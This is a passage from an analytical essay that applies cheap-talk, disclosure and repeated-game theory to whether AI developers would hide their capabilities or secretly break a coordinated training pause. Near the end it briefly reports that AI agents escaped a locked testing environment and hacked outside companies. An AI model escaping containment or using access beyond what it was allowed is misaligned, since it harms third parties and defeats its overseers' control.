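Anthropic's recent behaviour illustrates how strong these motives can be. UA.News reports that the company went public on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion. Eleven days later, on the day it announced the delay to its next model, it disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind recent encryption standards. According to Axios, the attack alarmed cryptographers even though experts said it would need impractical amounts of computing power. A company trying to look weaker than it was would be unlikely to have published this.

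Critics say that developers exaggerate the danger of their models. The Straits Times' *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* called fear "the ultimate sales pitch" after Anthropic announced in April that its Mythos model was too dangerous for general release. Mafinyani (2026), in *Too dangerous to release, too valuable to question*, reports that a funding round valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February and that its value on the secondary market, where existing shareholders sell, passed $1 trillion after the announcement. He attributes the increase to the announcement, but the timing alone can't establish that. He also reports that a security firm gave eight freely available models the vulnerabilities Anthropic had showcased, and that all eight detected the most prominent one. That is some evidence of exaggeration, though recognising a flaw that somebody has already found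 may be easier than discovering it.

Alexander (2026) argues in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that the warnings are not a ploy to raise share prices. He notes that researchers with no ties to the companies are just as worried, and that the companies' leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies. He may well be right about their motives, but investors can still infer from a sincere warning about a dangerous model that the company has a powerful one, which benefits the company whether or not it intended this.

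Outsiders have trouble telling whether a developer's claims about its model are true. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus passes on a friend's remark that it is impossible to disentangle real concerns from marketing. A rival would have the same difficulty working out how capable an unreleased model is.

### Two audiences

A developer under a pause would therefore want its rivals to think it weak and its investors to think it strong. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) analyses the credibility of a speaker in such a position, who knows which of two things is true and can address two audiences separately or together. In private, the speaker is credible to an audience only if it would tell that audience the truth in both cases. In public, it must tell both audiences the same thing, so its credibility depends on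 the sum of its incentives towards the two.

The next table applies this to a developer that may be above or below the limit. The numbers, again invented, show how much better off the developer is if the audience believes the truth than if it believes the opposite.

| True position | Rivals believe the truth | Investors believe the truth | Both do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the limit | −10 | +12 | +2 |
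| Below the limit | +10 | −4 | +6 |

Neither rivals nor investors can trust what the developer tells them in private. If it is above the limit, it gains 10 by telling its rivals that it is below. If it is below, it gains 4 by telling investors that it is above. (A developer with a strong model would gain more from telling investors the same thing, because they will eventually expect a product.) In public, honesty is better in both cases. A developer above the limit says so and accepts the pause because it wants to impress its investors. One below the limit admits it because claiming to be above would oblige it to stop training without a strong model. Farrell and Gibbons call this *mutual discipline*.

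The result depends on the numbers. If investors would pay only 8 for a strong model, a developer above the limit would lose 2 by telling the truth in public, so nobody could believe a developer that publicly claimed to be below it. Farrell and Gibbons describe a similar case, in which a firm can speak credibly to the capital market but always wants to discourage a competitor from entering its business. The competitor can learn something from the firm's public statements if the capital market matters more to the firm, but if the competitor matters more, those statements are worthless to investors too.

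The general idea has some experimental support. Battaglini and Makarov, in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, found clear evidence that adding a second audience changes communication between the speaker and the first. But the logic is less simple when there are more than two possibilities, as with developers that may be far behind the limit, close to it or over it. McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, found that with three possibilities, private messages can sometimes inform the audiences even though no public statement is credible.

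Private briefings can also undo mutual discipline. A developer can let investors try its unreleased model under a confidentiality agreement, so they can see for themselves what it does. The developer then gets its 12 from investors whatever it says in public. Its public statement affects only its rivals, and telling them the truth would lower its payoff by 10, so it would say "below".

Developers already give selected outsiders this kind of access. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic let a few vetted companies, including Apple and Amazon, use Mythos before any general release. Anthropic announced the model publicly at the same time, so it was not hiding the model. Under a pause, another developer could give the same access without announcing its model. It could not give access to many people, because each additional person might leak the secret, which raises *d*.

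The developer might not need to lie to its rivals. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that developers' published safety tests don't bring out everything their models can do, and that outsiders don't have enough information to tell how much the tests miss. Careless testing would explain this just as well as strategy. But a developer that wanted to look weak could send its rivals those test results while showing its investors a demonstration of what the model can really do.

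Sometimes a developer gains most by saying nothing. Suppose everyone thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the developer is above the limit. Investors will pay for a strong model if they think the chance is at least 25 per cent, while rivals will insist on a pause only if they think it is above 50. As long as the developer keeps quiet and neither audience draws any conclusion from its silence, investors treat it as strong and rivals treat it as weak. By the numbers in the table, silence is worth 12 to a developer above the limit and 10 to one below it, compared with 2 and 6 for an honest public statement. Farrell and Gibbons describe a manager with one promotion to give, who keeps two good candidates from leaving by not telling them which of them will get it.

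### Who would actually understate

The argument for under-reporting applies best to a close follower with an unreleased model. A few more months of training might bring the developer level with the leader, so its *v* is large. Outsiders can't test the model, so *d* is small. The developer can also raise money by demonstrating the model privately, without telling the public how capable it is.

A developer far behind has no reason to hide its position from rivals today, and its investors would like to hear that it is catching up, so it is more likely to exaggerate its progress. The ratchet effect gives it some reason to understate its progress, but only if it expects to be near a future limit.

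The argument is weakest for a leader whose best model is already on sale. Anyone can test the product, so *d* is close to 100 per cent if the company claims to have nothing that strong, and its customers chose it because they think it is ahead. But a public product shows only the minimum its developer can do. Between finishing GPT-4 and releasing it, OpenAI had the same opportunity to understate its capabilities as a follower with a hidden model. Anthropic's disclosure about encryption suggests that a leader in that position may prefer to boast, at least while no agreement would make it stop training for doing so.

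## What can outsiders infer from a developer's silence?

Silence helped the developer in the last example only because neither audience drew any conclusion from it. But rivals would surely wonder why a developer that could prove it was below the limit had not done so. Economists have shown that in some conditions rivals should assume the worst.

The argument concerns *verifiable evidence*, which a developer can withhold but cannot fake. A live test on questions the visitors choose comes close to meeting this definition, because a weak model will fail it whatever the developer has claimed. Such evidence can persuade even people who know the developer has a reason to lie.

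### Apples in a box

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagines a seller with boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are in each box. He may print the number on the label, print something vaguer such as "at least three", or leave the label blank. He may not lie, since buyers can count the apples afterwards and hold him to a guarantee.

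If a seller of boxed apples leaves the label blank, a sensible buyer concludes that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples could have said so and charged more. If the seller promises at least six apples, the buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. Buyers assume the lowest number that fits the label, so the seller can do no better than print the true number.

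Sellers with the fullest boxes disclose what they have so that buyers won't take them for average. This lowers the average among the sellers who are still silent, which gives those with the next-fullest boxes a reason to disclose, and so on down to the empty box. Economists call this *unravelling*. Grossman made the conditions as favourable to concealment as he could, with a single seller who has no competitors and will never meet the buyer again. The buyer only has to understand the seller's motives and needs no previous experience of him.

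*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who knows several facts about his product and can hide any of them but cannot lie about them. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism", assuming that anything the salesman leaves out is unfavourable, so the salesman tells him everything.

If the argument carried over to AI, developers below the limit would volunteer proof that they were, and rivals could assume that any developer that stayed silent was over it. But the argument assumes that a developer can prove what it wants rivals to believe and that doing so has no downside, and both assumptions are doubtful under a pause.

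### Proof of strength and proof of absence

Grossman's seller wants buyers to think he has many apples, so he only has to prove that he has *at least* a certain number. A developer that wants to look weak has to prove that its capability is *at most* a certain level. Demonstrating a model can't prove this, because the developer may also have a stronger one, as OpenAI did before it released GPT-4.

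*Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) describes a model by Wolinsky with evidence of this one-sided kind. The sender's evidence is a number, and she can show any amount up to it. Someone with evidence worth 70 can show 70 or 40 but not 90. She shows all 70 if she wants people to think the number is high, but if she wants them to think it is low, she cannot prove that she has no more than 70.

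Suppose a developer is equally likely to be at any of four levels of capability, numbered 1 to 4, and only level 4 is over the limit. Its rivals estimate its level by averaging the levels they think possible, and the developer wants that estimate to be as low as possible. The estimate starts at 2.5. If the developer is at level 2 and demonstrates its best model, rivals rule out level 1 and their estimate rises to 3. If it demonstrates a level 1 model instead, the estimate stays at 2.5, because a developer at any level could have done the same. No demonstration can lower the estimate, so developers at all four levels stay silent. Rivals therefore learn nothing from the silence, and the chance that the developer is over the limit is still one in four.

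Milgrom acknowledged that his result depends on an extreme form of verification. In his model, the buyer can check both the facts the salesman reports and the salesman's statement "I have reported everything I know". A developer under a pause would need to prove that same statement.

He also solved a version in which the buyer has time to hear only some of the facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one he heard. If a pause let developers submit five test results out of fifty, each would submit its five lowest scores, and sensible rivals would assume that the other forty-five were at least as high as the highest of the five. Rivals would learn something from this only if the developer had tested its strongest model.

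*Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) describes an equilibrium in which firms that cannot verify a fact reveal what they know by how much money they publicly waste. Suppose a developer loses one unit for each level in rivals' estimate of it. Across the four levels, developers at levels 1, 2, 3 and 4 would then waste 3, 2, 1 and 0 units respectively. All four would end up equally badly off, so none would gain by copying another. Rivals would learn every developer's level, but the waste would cancel the whole benefit of looking weak. Bertomeu and colleagues doubt that firms would naturally settle on such an arrangement.

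### If an audit could prove an upper bound

Suppose an audit could prove that a developer has nothing above a given level of capability, perhaps by accounting for all of its computers. The illustration that follows is based on disclosure theory and is not a published result about AI.

If the audit is free, the apple argument works in reverse. If nobody took the audit, rivals would estimate every developer at 2.5, so developers at levels 1 and 2 would take it to lower their estimates. Rivals would then know that any silent developer was at level 3 or 4 and would estimate 3.5. A developer at level 3 would then take the audit too, to lower its estimate to 3. Only developers at level 4 would stay silent, so rivals would know that any silent developer was over the limit.

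But suppose an audit is as bad for a developer as a 0.6 rise in its rivals' estimate of its level. The table adds 0.6 to the level rivals would believe after an audit and compares the total with their estimate of a silent developer, assuming that developers at levels 3 and 4 are the silent ones. Lower numbers are better for the developer.

| True level | Takes the audit | Stays silent | Better choice |
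|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 3.5 | Audit |
| 2 | 2.6 | 3.5 | Audit |
| 3 | 3.6 | 3.5 | Silence |
| 4 | 4.6 | 3.5 | Silence |

A developer at level 3 is below the limit and could prove it. The proof would lower its rivals' estimate of its level from 3.5 to 3, but that gain of 0.5 is less than the audit costs, so it stays silent. Its silence protects the developer at level 4, because rivals can't tell the two apart and should think there is an even chance that a silent developer is over the limit. Rivals therefore get reliable information only about the developers furthest from the frontier, which worry them least.

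The example has a second equilibrium. If rivals assumed that only a developer at level 4 would stay silent, a developer at level 3 would lose 4 by staying silent. It would therefore pay for the audit, which would make the rivals' assumption correct.

Bertomeu and colleagues use a test that economists first applied to cheap talk. Suppose a silent developer asks its rivals to read its silence as "level 3 or 4". Developers at both levels would gain if the rivals accepted this reading, while those at levels 1 and 2 would still prefer the audit. The reading is therefore accurate, and rivals have reason to accept it. Bertomeu and colleagues show that, when there are several equilibria, only the one with the least disclosure can pass this test. Here, that is the equilibrium in the table.

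By the same test, developers at levels 1, 2 and 3 all take an audit that costs less than 0.5. Level 3 drops out above 0.5, level 2 drops out above 1, and nobody takes the audit above 1.5. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001) attributes the general result to Verrecchia, who showed in 1983 that firms need better news to disclose when the fixed cost of disclosure is higher. Verrecchia later found that firms disclose more when their information is more precise, because withholding it then harms them more. An audit with a wide margin of error would presumably attract fewer developers.

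A developer at level 3 stays silent only because level 4 is so close. If the strongest developer were at level 6 instead, and developers at levels 3 and 6 both stayed silent, rivals would estimate a silent developer's level at 4.5. The developer at level 3 would then gain 1.5 from an audit, more than the audit's cost of 0.6. This fits a more general finding by Bertomeu and colleagues that full disclosure can persist despite moderate costs when very bad news is common enough. A developer just below the limit is therefore most likely to hide when rivals think nobody is far above it.

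The weakest part of the example is the assumption that a developer loses a little with each rise in its rivals' estimate. Rivals under a pause face a yes-or-no decision about whether silent developers can keep training. If they insisted that every silent developer stop, a developer at level 3 would disclose, because it would otherwise lose everything it could gain by continuing, which is probably far more than the cost of an audit. If they let silent developers continue because they could prove nothing against them, even a developer at level 1 would stay silent to save the cost of an audit. The pattern in the table requires a response between these two, such as rivals growing more suspicious and less cooperative as their estimate rises.

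### Why an audit might be expensive

A developer would probably worry less about the fee than about exposing its methods. It can prove its strength by showing one model, but to prove that it has no stronger one, it might have to open all its training runs and stored models to inspection. The inspector may then learn how the developer trains its systems, and a rival that got hold of those methods could catch up. OpenAI cited competition as well as safety when it withheld the details of GPT-4.

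An audit also creates a security risk, because every person or device with access to a model gives thieves another possible way to reach it, and a copied model is hard to get back. The audit's findings could also cause legal trouble, since a regulator or someone suing the developer might ask for them. Bertomeu and colleagues include verification, data gathering, and possible litigation from employees, regulators or competitors among the costs of disclosure. They note that a firm can also face litigation for *not* disclosing, which would give it a reason to disclose.

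There is little direct evidence of how much disclosure harms AI developers. One sign that people take this harm seriously is that *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) proposes a scheme in which developers would report on their models to governments but not to competitors. If potentially damaging information did go to other developers or to outside experts, the developer's name could be removed from it. There would be little need for either measure if disclosure did developers no harm.

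More capable developers probably also have more to lose from an audit. A developer at level 1 has few methods worth stealing, while one at level 3, which has the least to gain from an audit, may be using the same methods as the leader. If the loss from an audit were 0.1 at level 1 and 0.6 at level 3, the result would be the same as in the table.

### Innocent reasons for silence

A developer may also be silent because it has nothing to show. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without affecting the company's future earnings. Protecting trade secrets cannot explain this. His best-known answer is that investors cannot tell a manager who has no information from one who is hiding it, so a manager with bad news can pretend to have no information. Milgrom had suggested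 modelling concealment in much this way, but did not pursue it.

A developer may lack evidence because, for example, its model is halfway through training, the only qualified auditor is busy, or the company is too small to afford an audit. Suppose there are eight developers, two at each of the four levels. In each pair, one can get a free audit and the other can't get one at all, but outsiders don't know which is which.

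The four developers that cannot get an audit are silent whatever their level. The one at level 4 that could get an audit doesn't want it. If the one at level 3 that could get an audit also stays silent, the six silent developers are at levels 1, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 4, which average 2.83. A developer at level 3 would rather have its rivals believe it is at 2.83 than at 3, so it stays silent, although the audit would have cost it nothing. The developers at levels 1 and 2 that can get an audit take it.

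Two of the six silent developers are over the limit. If rivals treated all six as over it, they would be wrong about four, including one at level 1 that would have liked to prove its weakness. They would miss both developers that the pause was meant to stop if they assumed that all six were within the limit.

The excuse becomes less believable as evidence becomes easier to get. In this example, once fewer than a third of developers lack access to an audit, a developer at level 3 does better by disclosing. In *Module 4*, a set of lecture notes on company disclosure, Jiang (2025) similarly uses Dye's theory to predict that managers are more likely to disclose bad news as an earnings announcement approaches, because investors know that the managers probably have the figures by then. A developer that has no audit in the first week of a pause may not have had time to get one. If it still has none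 by the fifth month, rivals should be more suspicious, unless there are still too few auditors.

An audit can also be inconclusive. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* considers a seller whose test of a product is occasionally inconclusive. He reports a finding of high quality but says nothing about a finding of low quality, so when he is silent, buyers can't tell whether the test found low quality or was inconclusive. Tests of AI models are often inconclusive, so a developer whose audit showed that it was over the limit could withhold the result and let people assume that the audit was inconclusive.

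Silence may even come from the weakest developers. *Silence is Safest* (2018) argues that firms may keep quiet when they don't know who will receive the information, such as investors or a regulator, or what that audience wants. It predicts that the firms with the most extreme information will be the silent ones. A very weak developer might refuse an audit because the result could reach investors, and a very strong one because it could reach rivals. The two would look the same to outsiders, though only the strong one matters to the pause.

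*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026), a study of what buyers know about AI systems, describes unravelling as "frequently incomplete" in practice. For example, when nutrition labels were voluntary, makers of healthier foods tended to use them and makers of less healthy foods often did not. AI developers are likely to be selective too, according to the study, since they choose what goes into the "model cards" that describe their systems.

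However, companies sometimes volunteer bad news. Bertomeu and colleagues examined managers' earnings forecasts and found a substantial number of negative surprises, which a model with one fixed cost of disclosure would rule out. They explain this by supposing that the cost varies between companies and that outsiders cannot see it. For some companies the cost may even be negative, because disclosure brings its own benefit. A developer near the limit that badly needed to impress investors might be in that position, and would take the audit even though the result made its rivals more worried.

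## How does secret development undermine a pause that every developer wants?

A developer that secretly breaks a pause can gain ground on rivals that keep to it. *Against an AI Research Moratorium*, a 2023 post, gives every group competing for power through AI three choices: join the moratorium, refuse openly, or "stealth-defect" by joining in public while defecting in private. Groups that join sincerely lose ground to those that stealth-defect. The post therefore predicts a covert arms race in which the most secretive groups would probably get the strongest systems first, and the public would have no idea what was happening in their laboratories.

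Commenters on the post thought this made cheating sound too easy. One doubted that anyone could cheat unnoticed, since only a few laboratories could train a model like GPT-4 within six to twelve months, and outsiders more or less knew which ones. The same commenter pointed to the pages of contributors in OpenAI's GPT-4 report. With so many people involved, somebody would probably talk. If each person who knew had an independent 1 per cent chance of talking, a secret shared by 50 people would have about a 40 per cent chance of getting out, and one shared by 250 would have a 92 per cent chance.

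Secrecy would also slow the work down. A laboratory that secretly continues after publicly promising to stop needs capable people who won't reveal the work. Another commenter noted that it can't easily ask candidates whether they would keep quiet, because anyone who says no already knows too much. The best counterexample the commenter could think of to this difficulty was Volkswagen, which rigged its emissions tests, but the commenter didn't know how many employees had known.

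Another reply argued that if the three leading laboratories stop and the fourth continues in secret, the fourth still has to make up their lead, at whatever speed secrecy allows. Suppose secrecy halves its speed. A laboratory six months behind would end a six-month pause still three months behind, while one two weeks behind would catch up after four weeks and finish the pause eleven weeks ahead. The danger therefore comes mostly from close followers and the leader.

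All this makes a secret breach slower and riskier than the post implied. Whether a developer would attempt one anyway depends on what it wants.

### Two games that look alike

One commenter compared AI developers to people pushing a bus full of children, their own included, towards a precipice and earning money for every step. In this analogy, anyone who understood the situation would stop, whatever the others did. In another commenter's version, the precipice is hidden by fog and may not exist, and twenty other people are pushing, most of whom seem to think there is no precipice. One person can keep the bus moving alone, and anyone pushing could probably pretend to have stopped.

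In the second version, a pusher's best choice may depend on what the other pushers do. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each player does better by breaking the pause, whatever the others do. In an *assurance game*, each player would rather stop if the others stop, and keeps going only because it fears they won't. The earlier example of two developers is an assurance game if being the only one to train is worth 3, and a prisoner's dilemma if it is worth 5.

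Competitive pressure among AI developers is consistent with either a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. In both, everyone prefers a joint pause to a joint race, and nobody wants to stop alone. The games differ in what a developer would do if it were certain that everyone else had stopped and that nobody could see what it did next. It would stop too in an assurance game, but it would train in a prisoner's dilemma. Journalists usually describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* did so in July 2026, after more than 1,200 employees of AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework to slow development. The signatories said that competitive pressure kept any single laboratory from slowing down alone, which would be true in either game.

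At the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos in January 2026, the heads of two AI developers said they would prefer slower progress. Observer's *Dario Amodei Challenges Jensen Huang’s Vision of Global A.I. Integration* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted AI to develop more slowly so that society could get its deployment right, but said that this "would require some coordination". According to a World Economic Forum transcript, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who was on the same panel, thought AI could match people at everything in one or two years and wished he had the five to ten that Hassabis expected.

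When the moderator told Amodei that he could just slow down, Amodei said he couldn't, because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace and an enforceable agreement with them would be very hard to get. If the United States stopped selling them chips, he said, the competition would be between him and Hassabis, and he was "very confident" that the two of them could work that out.

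Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help* reports that Hassabis said "I think so" when asked on a panel whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined in. It concludes that AI executives were in a prisoner's dilemma.

Amodei seems to think that he and Hassabis are in an assurance game, or at least that they could monitor each other. Hassabis's answer is weaker evidence of an assurance game than it sounds, because a developer in a prisoner's dilemma would also advocate a universal pause. It gets 4 if everyone stops and only 2 if everyone trains. It would then train in secret while the others paused, to get 5. Berkowitz reported that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace that September, but a developer that intended to cheat would have endorsed it too.

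### Why good intentions may not be enough

Even if Hassabis and Amodei meant what they said and every leading developer agrees with them, the pause can still fail because each developer has to guess what the others want.

Suppose every developer believes that one in five of its rivals values training alone at 5 and would cheat, another one in five values it at 3.7 and so only just prefers a joint pause, and the other three in five value it at 3. Suppose each developer also knows that the others believe this. A developer that values training alone at 3.7 will pause only if it is at least 87 per cent sure that its rival will. It can be at most 80 per cent sure, because one in five would cheat, so it trains. That leaves at most 60 per cent of developers that might pause. Those that value training alone at 3 need to be two-thirds sure that their rival will pause, so they train too.

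No developer pauses, even though four in five wanted to. The result would be the same if no one were developing in secret, as long as every developer believed that others were.

If developers could see each other's training, a cheat's advantage would last only until its rivals noticed and resumed their own. Suppose they notice after a fraction *f* of the pause. A cheat that values training alone at 5 then gets 5 for that part and 2 for the rest, an average of

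5*f* + 2(1 − *f*).

This exceeds the 4 from pausing only when *f* is above two-thirds. In a six-month pause, a developer that would otherwise be in a prisoner's dilemma would therefore prefer to keep the pause if its rivals would notice a breach within four months. If training alone were worth 10, they would have to notice within a month and a half. The *detection lag*, the time between a breach and its discovery, can therefore determine which of the two games the developers are playing. The calculation makes the pause look more stable than it is, because it assumes that the cheat's head start is worth nothing once its rivals start training again.

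### When a state would choose to stop

Amodei's doubts at Davos were about states. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue that a moratorium on superintelligence (AI far better than people at virtually all economically relevant work) can be in a state's own interest. The preprint has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its seven co-authors work at the Future of Life Institute.

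In the model, two states each choose whether to race or pause. Racing carries a 15 per cent risk of a catastrophe that would ruin both, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. The states' choices also depend on how far ahead the leader is, how much better it is to win than to lose, how sure anyone can be about what it takes to build superintelligence, and how bad a loss of control would be compared with the benefit of winning safely.

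If loss of control is bad enough, both states pause. If it worries them less than the rival winning, the only stable outcome is a race, especially when the two are nearly level. Roussel and colleagues call this situation Preemption, and the prisoner's dilemma is one case of it. They also describe Trust, which is an assurance game, and Subversion, in which the leader pauses for fear of catastrophe while the follower races, hoping to overtake the leader. A leader that pauses in Subversion has good reason to worry about how far behind the follower really is.

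Suppose, as a rough calculation, that a safe win is worth 1, a loss of control is worth −*C*, and the chance of losing control is 15%. A state that was sure to win unless it lost control would expect 0.85 − 0.15*C* from racing, which is negative once *C* exceeds about 5.7. A government that equates loss of control with human extinction would put *C* far above that, but one that imagines an expensive accident might not. Roussel and colleagues think there is limited room for a moratorium now, but that it is growing because experts, governments and the public increasingly see the danger as serious. A smaller advantage for the winner and more uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence would also help.

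The model does not include secret defection. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that self-interest may not be enough to make a moratorium feasible, citing the lack of ways to verify AI agreements as an example. In Trust, this could be the main obstacle, because two states that both want to stop may race anyway if neither can see what the other is doing.

### A race against a moving safety threshold

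*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that see each other's progress only after a delay. Fudenberg and Koh ask when these companies, which care only about profit, would slow AI to a safe pace without a government making them. Each company can change its speed at any moment and can start again after stopping, unlike the companies in the two economists' earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*.

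Each of the two companies has a capability level and chooses how fast to raise it, from speed 0 (pausing) to speed 1 (racing). The frontier is the higher of the two levels. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or how well prepared institutions are, rises at a constant speed *g*, slower than racing. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster may happen at any moment and would end both companies' profits for good. The rate at which disasters arrive is the *hazard*, λ.

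Two companies are *pacing* when they keep the frontier exactly on the threshold, advancing capability only as fast as safety work allows. The frontier moves as fast as the fastest company pushes it, so if two equally advanced companies are racing and only one slows down, the danger stays the same and the company that slowed earns less.

A company with capability *A*, whose rival has capability *B*, earns profits at the rate

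e^(α*A* − β*B*).

α measures how much a company gains from its own progress, and β how much it loses from its rival's. A discount rate *r* makes later profits worth less than earlier ones. The figures that follow use values from one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α = 2, β = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = 1/2, but keep the hazard constant above the threshold, which makes the sums easier. With these values, one more unit of capability multiplies a company's profits by 7.4, and one more unit for its rival cuts them by 63 per cent.

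If both companies pace forever, each company's profits grow at a rate of 0.5. The discount rate is 3, so each company's future is worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.4 per unit of current profit. If both race forever from the threshold, profits grow at a rate of 1 but may end at any moment, so the future is worth 1/(2 + λ) per unit of current profit.

When the hazard λ is below 0.5, either company can secure more than 0.4 by racing, whatever its rival does, so no agreement to pace forever can last. At a hazard of 0.3, for example, racing is worth 0.43.

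When λ is between 0.5 and 1, pacing is worth more than racing to both companies, and an agreement to pace can hold. But this is again an assurance game, in which racing is also an equilibrium because a company that expects its rival to race does best by racing too. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, where the hazard rises with distance above the threshold, a company with a small lead considers slowing to the safe pace until its rival draws level. If the rival will race regardless, slowing down is worth 0.3396 to the leader and racing at once is worth 0.3448. The leader therefore races, although it gains only 1.5 per cent by doing so.

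When λ is above 1, unconditional racing is no longer an equilibrium. A leader would rather slow to the threshold for a while, and let its rival close part of the gap, than take the risk of racing.

Faster safety work, a higher hazard and more patience all favour pacing. Any concern for people outside the two companies would also favour it, since they count only their own lost profits as the cost of a disaster.

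### What a period of secrecy does

So far each company has been able to see the other's capability at all times. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that every new model stays internal for a fixed time *L*. The rival learns of the model only when its developer deploys it, and the model earns profits or creates risk only from then on. The companies start with equal capability, and each knows that the other has paced until now. Each keeps pacing as long as everything it observes is consistent with the other doing the same. If it ever observes anything else, it races from then on.

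A company that cheats builds a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* in the time *L* before its rival can react. Both companies then race at the same top speed, so the rival never closes the gap, and the cheat earns more than it would in a level race until disaster strikes.

With the values above, cheating is worth

*B*(*L*) = 1/(1.5 + λ) − e^(−(1.5 + λ)*L*) × 0.5 / ((1.5 + λ)(2 + λ)).

If the rival notices at once, so that *L* is 0, this comes to 1/(2 + λ), the same as racing from the start. As *L* grows, it rises towards 1/(1.5 + λ), the value of cheating that nobody ever discovers. Pacing can last while *B*(*L*) is no more than the 0.4 that pacing is worth. The longest lag that allows it, *L*\*, is the one at which the two are equal:

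*L*\* = −ln[0.8(2 + λ)(1 − λ)] / (1.5 + λ).

The last column of the table shows how much more profit a cheating developer with a lag of *L*\* would earn with its head start than in a level race.

| Hazard λ | Cheating, noticed at once | Cheating, never noticed | Longest lag *L*\* | Extra profit from the head start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.476 | 0.09 | 4% |
| 0.75 | 0.364 | 0.444 | 0.27 | 14% |
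| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.417 | 0.61 | 36% |

The model's unit of lag is the time a racing company takes to gain one unit of capability. Nobody has measured that time for AI, so the lags can't be converted into months. The extra profit from a head start is easier to interpret. At a hazard of 0.6, pacing breaks down if a company can secretly build a head start that would raise its profits by more than about 4 per cent. At a hazard of 0.9, pacing can withstand a head start that would raise profits by 36 per cent.

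A company that spent one unit of time above the threshold would face a 45 per cent chance of disaster at a hazard of 0.6 and a 59 per cent chance at 0.9. It takes hazards this high to hold the company back because its own progress could multiply its profits by 7.4 over the same time. The figures depend on the values of α, β and *g*, so they don't show how dangerous real AI has to be before companies slow down.

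More generally, secrecy matters only when the hazard is intermediate. When the hazard is below 0.5, the companies would not pace even if they could see everything. When it is 1 or more, even cheating that nobody ever noticed would gain a company nothing over pacing, because the cheater runs the same risk of disaster as everyone else. Between those values, the length of the lag determines whether pacing can hold. However, racing is an equilibrium at every lag, even when the hazard is high, so two companies that could safely trust each other may still race because neither trusts the other.

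Better safety work makes secrecy easier to tolerate, because pacing would be more valuable and a developer that cheated would gain less ground on a rival that kept to the agreement. If the threshold rose at 0.6 of racing speed instead of 0.5, the longest tolerable lag at a hazard of 0.75 would increase from 0.27 to 0.83.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress before deployment, for instance by letting an outside evaluator track it from within the company. In the model, this shortens *L*, perhaps to zero.

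### What the model leaves out

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can delay the discovery of what they have built, but they can't lie about it, and everything comes out after a lag *L*. A real developer could choose its own lag by keeping its strongest AI model internal and selling a weaker one.

The model's version of pacing would also reward under-reporting. When one company is behind, pacing allows it to race until it catches up, while the leader chooses when to slow down and wait. In the model, the leader can see when the follower has caught up, but under a real agreement the follower could claim to be still behind and keep racing, at twice the agreed speed in the worked example.

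The model also assumes that both companies know exactly where the safety threshold is. In reality its location is probably unclear, as in Tegmark's description of a cliff covered in fog. If two developers disagree about the threshold, the more optimistic one may pass the other's estimate in good faith. Its rival would see a breach and start to race. Inaccurate monitoring could also start a race, and because the punishment in the model is permanent, one mistake would be enough to end the pause for good.

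Secret breaches would be more likely with more than two developers. If each of ten developers had an independent 5 per cent chance of cheating, the chance that at least one would cheat is about 40 per cent. Developers would also differ in size, lead and willingness to take risks, whereas the two companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model have the same profit formula, top speed and lag.

It no longer looks safe to assume that an internal model is harmless until it is deployed. In July 2026, according to Axios, OpenAI revealed that its own AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. If hidden models are dangerous, a developer that cheats takes on some of the risk sooner, which makes cheating less attractive. But a hidden model may also help to build the next one. Axios reports that Claude now writes more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's internal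 code. In the model of the pause, every developer has the same top speed, and a cheat's lead stops growing once its rival reacts. If the hidden model made its developer faster, the lead would keep growing, and the longest tolerable lag would be shorter than the table shows. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

### Could one secret breach end the game?

*Why I Think Pause is Impossible* argues that no rational actor can choose to pause, however dangerous it thinks superintelligence is. The post is mainly about states, but the reasoning would apply to companies too.

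According to the post, every proposal for a coordinated pause relies on the *folk theorem*, a result about repeated games. Players can keep cooperating if they care enough about future rounds, because anyone who cheats today loses the benefits of cooperation tomorrow. But the post argues that at some level of capability on the way to superintelligence, a developer's rivals can no longer catch up and will give in. A developer that reaches this level has no future rounds to worry about. Research that leads past it can look exactly like ordinary or safety research until it gets there, whereas everyone would know within minutes if a state used a nuclear bomb.

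The post overstates what the folk theorem needs when it claims that there must be some chance of the game going on for ever. A game with a 90 per cent chance of continuing after each round will certainly end at some point, yet players can still cooperate in it because another round is always likely. A footnote in the post makes the better point that an ordinary repeated game ends at random, whereas here a player can end the game and be rewarded for doing so.

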